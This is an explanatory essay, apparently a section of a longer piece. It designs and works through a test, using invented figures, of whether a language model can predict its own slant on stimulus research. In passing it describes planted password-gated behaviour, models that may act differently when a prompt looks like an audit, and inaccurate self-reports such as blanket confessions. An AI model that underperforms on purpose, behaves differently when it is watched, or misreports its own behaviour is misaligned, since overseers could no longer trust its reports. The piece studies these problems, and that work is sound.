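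Other researchers train models to report their own behaviour. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work at OpenAI in which a model writes a confession after its main answer. Training rewards the confession's honesty separately from the answer's quality, so admitting a fault doesn't reduce the model's reward. The trained models rarely failed to confess misbehaviour. But someone has to check the confessions during training, and a broken rule is much easier to check than a slanted account of the stimulus. If the grader can't measure the slant, it may reward any admission that sounds humble. Training that lowers people's blind-spot scores carries the same risk.

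*Introspection Adapters* (2026) avoids this problem by planting the behaviours. The researchers train many versions of one model, each with a known behaviour, such as answering maths questions correctly only when given a password. They then train a single add-on that makes each version describe its own behaviour, and use a further stage to discourage false reports. This method would suit planted slants on economic questions, but an add-on trained on them might still miss a slant the model picked up gradually in pretraining. Training a model on its own behavioural record has a similar weakness, since Blandfort and Pawar found that the gains depended on the kinds of question used in training.

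Better reports wouldn't change the model's main answers, but they could still help their readers. If a model correctly reports that its multiplier estimates are about 0.3 higher than those a panel of economists would give, a user who trusts the panel can subtract 0.3.

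## A complete test worked through with numbers

The following is a proposed test of whether a model knows its own slant on the 2009 stimulus, worked through with invented figures for two models. It has five steps:

1. Write pairs of study summaries. Both versions in a pair describe the same invented study, with the same data and methods, but one reports a result favourable to the stimulus and the other reports the opposite.
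2. In sessions that don't mention any study, ask the model how likely it thinks the favourable claim is. This is its prior belief.
3. Have the model rate each summary in a new session, from 0 (the methods are certainly unsound) to 10 (they are certainly sound).
4. Take the difference between the two ratings and subtract the gap that the prior belief would justify. The remainder is the measured slant.
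5. Ask the model to predict this slant, ask it the same question about capable AI systems in general, and ask other models to predict it too.

### Measuring the slant

Researchers have to decide how fully the summaries should describe each study's methods. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave AI agents identical medical data in which an exposure caused cancer. The model GLM-5.2 always concluded that the exposure was harmful when it was labelled as alcohol, but did so only 12 per cent of the time when it was labelled as a COVID-19 vaccine. The vaccine figure rose to 46 per cent when the instructions stated exactly which effect to estimate and which variables came after the exposure. Vague summaries therefore leave more room for slant, while very detailed ones may hide a slant that would appear in ordinary use. A sensible compromise is to make the summaries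 about as detailed as a published abstract.

Researchers shouldn't measure the prior belief with a single phrasing. Yang used nine versions of the prompt and three phrasings of each claim, and had each agent make 162 comparisons per subject. Those comparisons show only which claims an agent finds more likely. This test needs probabilities, so researchers would have to ask for them directly, again varying the wording.

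Separate sessions matter because earlier messages can influence later judgments. *AMEL* (2026) found that earlier messages changed a model's most common verdict in 15.3 per cent of the cases tested. Showing both versions side by side would also be risky. *Tampered ML* (2026) found that models comparing research designs often change their choice when the order of the designs changes.

Suppose one set of summaries concerns the claim that the Recovery Act added more than 1.5 million jobs, and the model gives that claim a probability of 80 per cent. It rates the favourable versions 7.35 on average and the unfavourable ones 3.20, a gap of 4.15. If good studies are right 90 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, the model's prior belief justifies a gap of 25.5 percentage points, or 2.55 on the rating scale.

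slant = 4.15 − 2.55 = 1.60

The table gives the same calculation for five types of question. A positive slant favours studies that make the government's package look good.

| Favourable claim | Prior belief | Gap in ratings | Fair gap | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2009 Act added many jobs | 80% | 4.15 | 2.55 | 1.6 |
| It raised output substantially | 70% | 2.64 | 1.64 | 1.0 |
| States spent their grants | 60% | 1.21 | 0.81 | 0.4 |
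| The added debt did little long-run harm | 40% | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.0 |
| The 2021 package added little to inflation | 30% | −2.14 | −1.64 | −0.5 |

On debt, the model rates the unfavourable studies higher, but only by as much as its prior belief justifies, so it has no slant on that question. The last question, on inflation, has the opposite political charge to the one on jobs. The model is too generous to studies finding that the 2009 package created jobs, and also to studies finding that the 2021 package caused inflation. This looks more like a tendency to favour evidence that fiscal policy has large effects than like loyalty to the Democrats.

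### Comparing the predictions

Next, researchers show the model the summaries, explain how they calculate the slant, and ask it to predict the result for each type of question. For the generic control, they ask it in separate sessions to predict the average result for capable AI systems.

| Question | Measured slant | Self-prediction | Error | Generic prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
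| Jobs | 1.6 | 0.2 | −1.4 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Output | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Grants | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Debt | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Inflation | −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.6 | −0.1 | +0.4 |

The signed bias is the average error:

self: (−1.4 − 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.0 + 0.6) ÷ 5 = −0.4

generic: (−0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4) ÷ 5 = 0.0

The generic predictions have no signed bias because their errors cancel out, even though none of them is exactly right. The mean absolute error avoids this by ignoring the signs:

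self: (1.4 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.0 + 0.6) ÷ 5 = 0.64

generic: (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4) ÷ 5 = 0.24

For the correlation, researchers first subtract each column's average from its entries. The measured slants average 0.5, so their deviations are 1.1, 0.5, −0.1, −0.5 and −1.0. The self-predictions average 0.1, so theirs are 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.0. The generic predictions average 0.5, so theirs are 0.7, 0.4, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.6. The correlation is the sum of the products of two sets of deviations, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares:

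self: 0.22 ÷ √(2.72 × 0.04) = 0.67

generic: 1.74 ÷ √(2.72 × 1.14) = 0.99

### Why a correlation of 0.67 is not self-knowledge

The model predicts almost no slant anywhere. Its predictions range over 0.2 points, while its measured slants range over 2.1. Its correlation is still 0.67, far higher than most of those that Blandfort and Pawar found. A correlation ignores this difference in scale, so a model can score well while predicting almost none of its slant.

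The small variation in the model's self-predictions is also easy to explain without self-knowledge. They were highest for jobs and output, where it also predicted the most slant for AI systems in general. Those general predictions follow its actual slant much more closely than its self-predictions do. The model evidently has useful information about how AI systems lean but doesn't use it to predict its own slant. On inflation, where its slant changes direction, only the general prediction has the right sign.

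Five points are also too few to give a reliable correlation. The 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.67 runs from about −0.52 to 0.98. If the model had answered 0.2 instead of 0.1 for inflation, the correlation would have fallen to 0.33.

This model's slant is so typical that the test could hardly have shown self-knowledge even if the model had it. The generic predictions were off by only 0.24 on average, so the model's predictions about itself could not have been much more accurate. A model with an unusual slant would give a fairer test.

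### A model that passes

A second invented model gives the same generic predictions as the first but has a different slant. It is nearly even-handed on jobs, favours the critics on grants to states, and is too favourable to studies that find the 2021 package did not cause inflation. This time the table includes the average prediction by other models, which were given the same summaries and told which model they were predicting.

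| Question | Measured slant | Self-prediction | Generic prediction | Other models' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Output | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Grants | −0.9 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Debt | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Inflation | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| *Signed bias* | | −0.04 | +0.28 | +0.20 |
| *Mean absolute error* | | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| *Correlation with measured slant* | | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

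To pass, a model's predictions should meet five conditions, with thresholds that researchers set before they see the results:

- **Right direction.** The prediction has the correct sign wherever the slant is clearly different from zero. The second model gets the sign right on jobs, output, grants and inflation.
- **Right size.** The second model's average error is 0.16 on slants as large as 1.1. A model that predicted only a tenth of each slant would have a perfect correlation but would fail this condition.
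- **Better than the generic control.** The self-prediction should also beat other models' predictions. Here its average error is less than a third of either.
- **Stable across askers.** Researchers ask for a prediction about the same set of ratings while posing as a progressive, as a conservative and as nobody in particular. If the second model predicts 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 for jobs, it passes. A model that admits to a pro-government slant only when a conservative asks fails.
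- **True where this model differs from others.** The second model is right about grants and inflation, where general knowledge about AI systems would have given the wrong sign.

A model could meet all five conditions without knowing its general tendencies, because it has the summaries when it makes its predictions and could work out how it would rate each one, then report the difference. Blandfort and Pawar found signs of something similar when they asked models to predict named models' scores on test questions. In preliminary data, models' predictions about themselves correlated with their own scores at 0.41, and their predictions about other models correlated with those models' scores at 0.21. But the predictions about other models correlated more strongly with the predicting model's own scores (0.28), as if each model had partly been answering the questions itself. The apparent self-knowledge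 disappeared in the final data.

Researchers can therefore repeat the prediction step, giving the model only a description of each question type. If the model still passes, it has information about its slant beyond how it would rate particular summaries. That information might come from introspection, or from an article about this particular model in its training data.

### How the test can go wrong

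When a test has few question types, a single answer can change the result, as the first model's answer on inflation did. Published research can have the same problem. Törnberg and Schimmel report that the models with the strongest left-wing lean moved furthest right for a conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. But they tested only six models, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 0.98.

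If a model's ratings vary a lot between sessions, the noise ceiling will be too low for the test to show whether the model can recognise its slant. Researchers can check for this by randomly splitting the ratings into two halves and seeing whether the slants from each half correlate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against reducing the noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, because this changes the behaviour being measured. For example, a model that answers "yes" 60 per cent of the time at the normal setting may answer "yes" every time at the lowest one.

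A model may rate studies more carefully when the prompt looks like a bias test. Törnberg and Schimmel found that telling models an academic was auditing them hardly changed their political answers compared with giving no introduction, which would make sense if the bare questions already looked like an audit. Researchers can put the same summaries into an ordinary task, such as helping a student choose sources for an essay. If the slant is much larger there, the original test understates the model's usual slant. When researchers ask the model to predict its own slant, they should also specify which setting they mean.

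The correction for prior beliefs may be the design's weakest point. The first model's slant on jobs was 1.60. If the model believed that good studies are right only 70 per cent of the time, the fair gap would shrink and the slant would be 2.93. If its true prior belief were 95 per cent instead of 80, the slant would be almost zero. Even a five-point error in the prior belief would change the slant by about 0.5, and using more summaries wouldn't help, because the same error would affect all of them.

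One check uses pairs of results that the model has said are equally likely, so the fair gap is close to zero however reliable the model thinks studies are. Another swaps which method produces which result. Yang did this with two sets of medical data. In one, a questionable statistical adjustment hid a real harm, and in the other it created a false one. When the adjustment hid the harm, GLM-5.2 chose it in 72 per cent of the vaccine analyses and 40 per cent of the alcohol analyses. When the adjustment created a harm, the model chose it in none of the vaccine analyses and 20 per cent of the alcohol analyses. The model seems to have judged the method by its result. But an analyst who is confident that vaccines don't cause this cancer could reasonably treat a harmful result as a sign of a bad method, so the swap doesn't remove the need to correct for prior beliefs.

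**Blanket confession.** Some models admit to faults they don't have. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 admitted to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, each on 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant questions. The rate for two Qwen models was 0 to 2.5 per cent. In the stimulus test, a model that always confesses would predict a similar slant for every question, even where it has none. If the first model had predicted 0.5 for all five questions, its signed bias would have been zero and its mean absolute error 0.64, the same as before. Only the lack of correlation would have shown that the confession was uninformative.

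Researchers should also ask open questions, such as "What did the stimulus achieve?", but unlike the 0 to 10 ratings, the answers need a grader, who may also be slanted. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), AI judges decided whether a text supported one of two people or neither. Typing errors and informal spelling made them switch from "neither" to one of the people far more often than the reverse, by up to 120 to 1. A grader might similarly see more slant in a carelessly typed answer. Even on clean text, Llama 3.1 chose the second person about twice as often as the first, while GPT-5.4 chose them almost equally.

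A model shouldn't grade its own answers either. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that models' bias towards their own work varied with the model and the quality being judged, and that Llama models marked their own work down on faithfulness to the source. To detect a slanted grader, researchers can give it texts with a known political lean, each paired with a version that leans equally the other way. A fair grader should give the two texts in each pair equal and opposite scores.

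### How large the test needs to be

Miller's formula for comparing two models can also compare two versions of a summary. It gives the number of independent pairs needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a slant at the usual 5 per cent significance level:

pairs = 7.84 × (variance between pairs + 2 × variance between repeats ÷ number of repeats) ÷ slant²

Suppose that both variances are 1 and that researchers want to detect a slant of 0.5 on one type of question.

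| Repeats of each version | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 38 |
| 20 | 35 |

Beyond about ten repeats, writing more studies helps more than asking again. But more repeats are useful for drawing conclusions about one particular pair. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a study of brand recommendations, found that ten repeats gave only a 43 to 63 per cent chance of detecting even a large effect in a single case, and that 15 to 25 were needed for an 80 per cent chance.

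The pairs must describe genuinely different studies. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a model's accuracy on sets of 100 maths problems. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 were variations on ten templates.

The formula for effective judges also applies to such copies. At the correlation of 0.74 that Qiu found, 12 pairs made by rewording three studies four times each count as only 12 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.74), or about 3.7, independent pairs. The correlation was only about 0.04 for software tasks from the same code repository, so researchers should estimate it for their own summaries in a small pilot.

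They also need more than five types of question. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that detecting a correlation of 0.50 with 80 per cent probability takes about 29 points. Comparing the self-prediction with the generic one takes a similar number. If the self-prediction is closer by 0.2 on average, and this advantage has a standard deviation of 0.4 across questions, Miller's approach gives 7.84 × 0.4² ÷ 0.2², or about 32 types.

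A usable test would therefore have about 30 types of question, 12 independent pairs for each type, and ten repeats of each version, for a total of 7,200 ratings per model. If slants varied between questions as much as the first model's did, the noise ceiling would be about 0.93, so noise would hide little of any self-knowledge the model had. But with 12 pairs, the test would reliably detect a slant on any one type only if it were about 0.9 or larger. To find out which way a model leans on the jobs question, researchers would need about 40 pairs for it.

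They should also be careful with error bars on small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with right-or-wrong questions and found that the usual 95 per cent intervals contained the true score only 92.5 per cent of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. For these questions they recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions. The usual intervals can also be too narrow for average ratings, which need a different formula.
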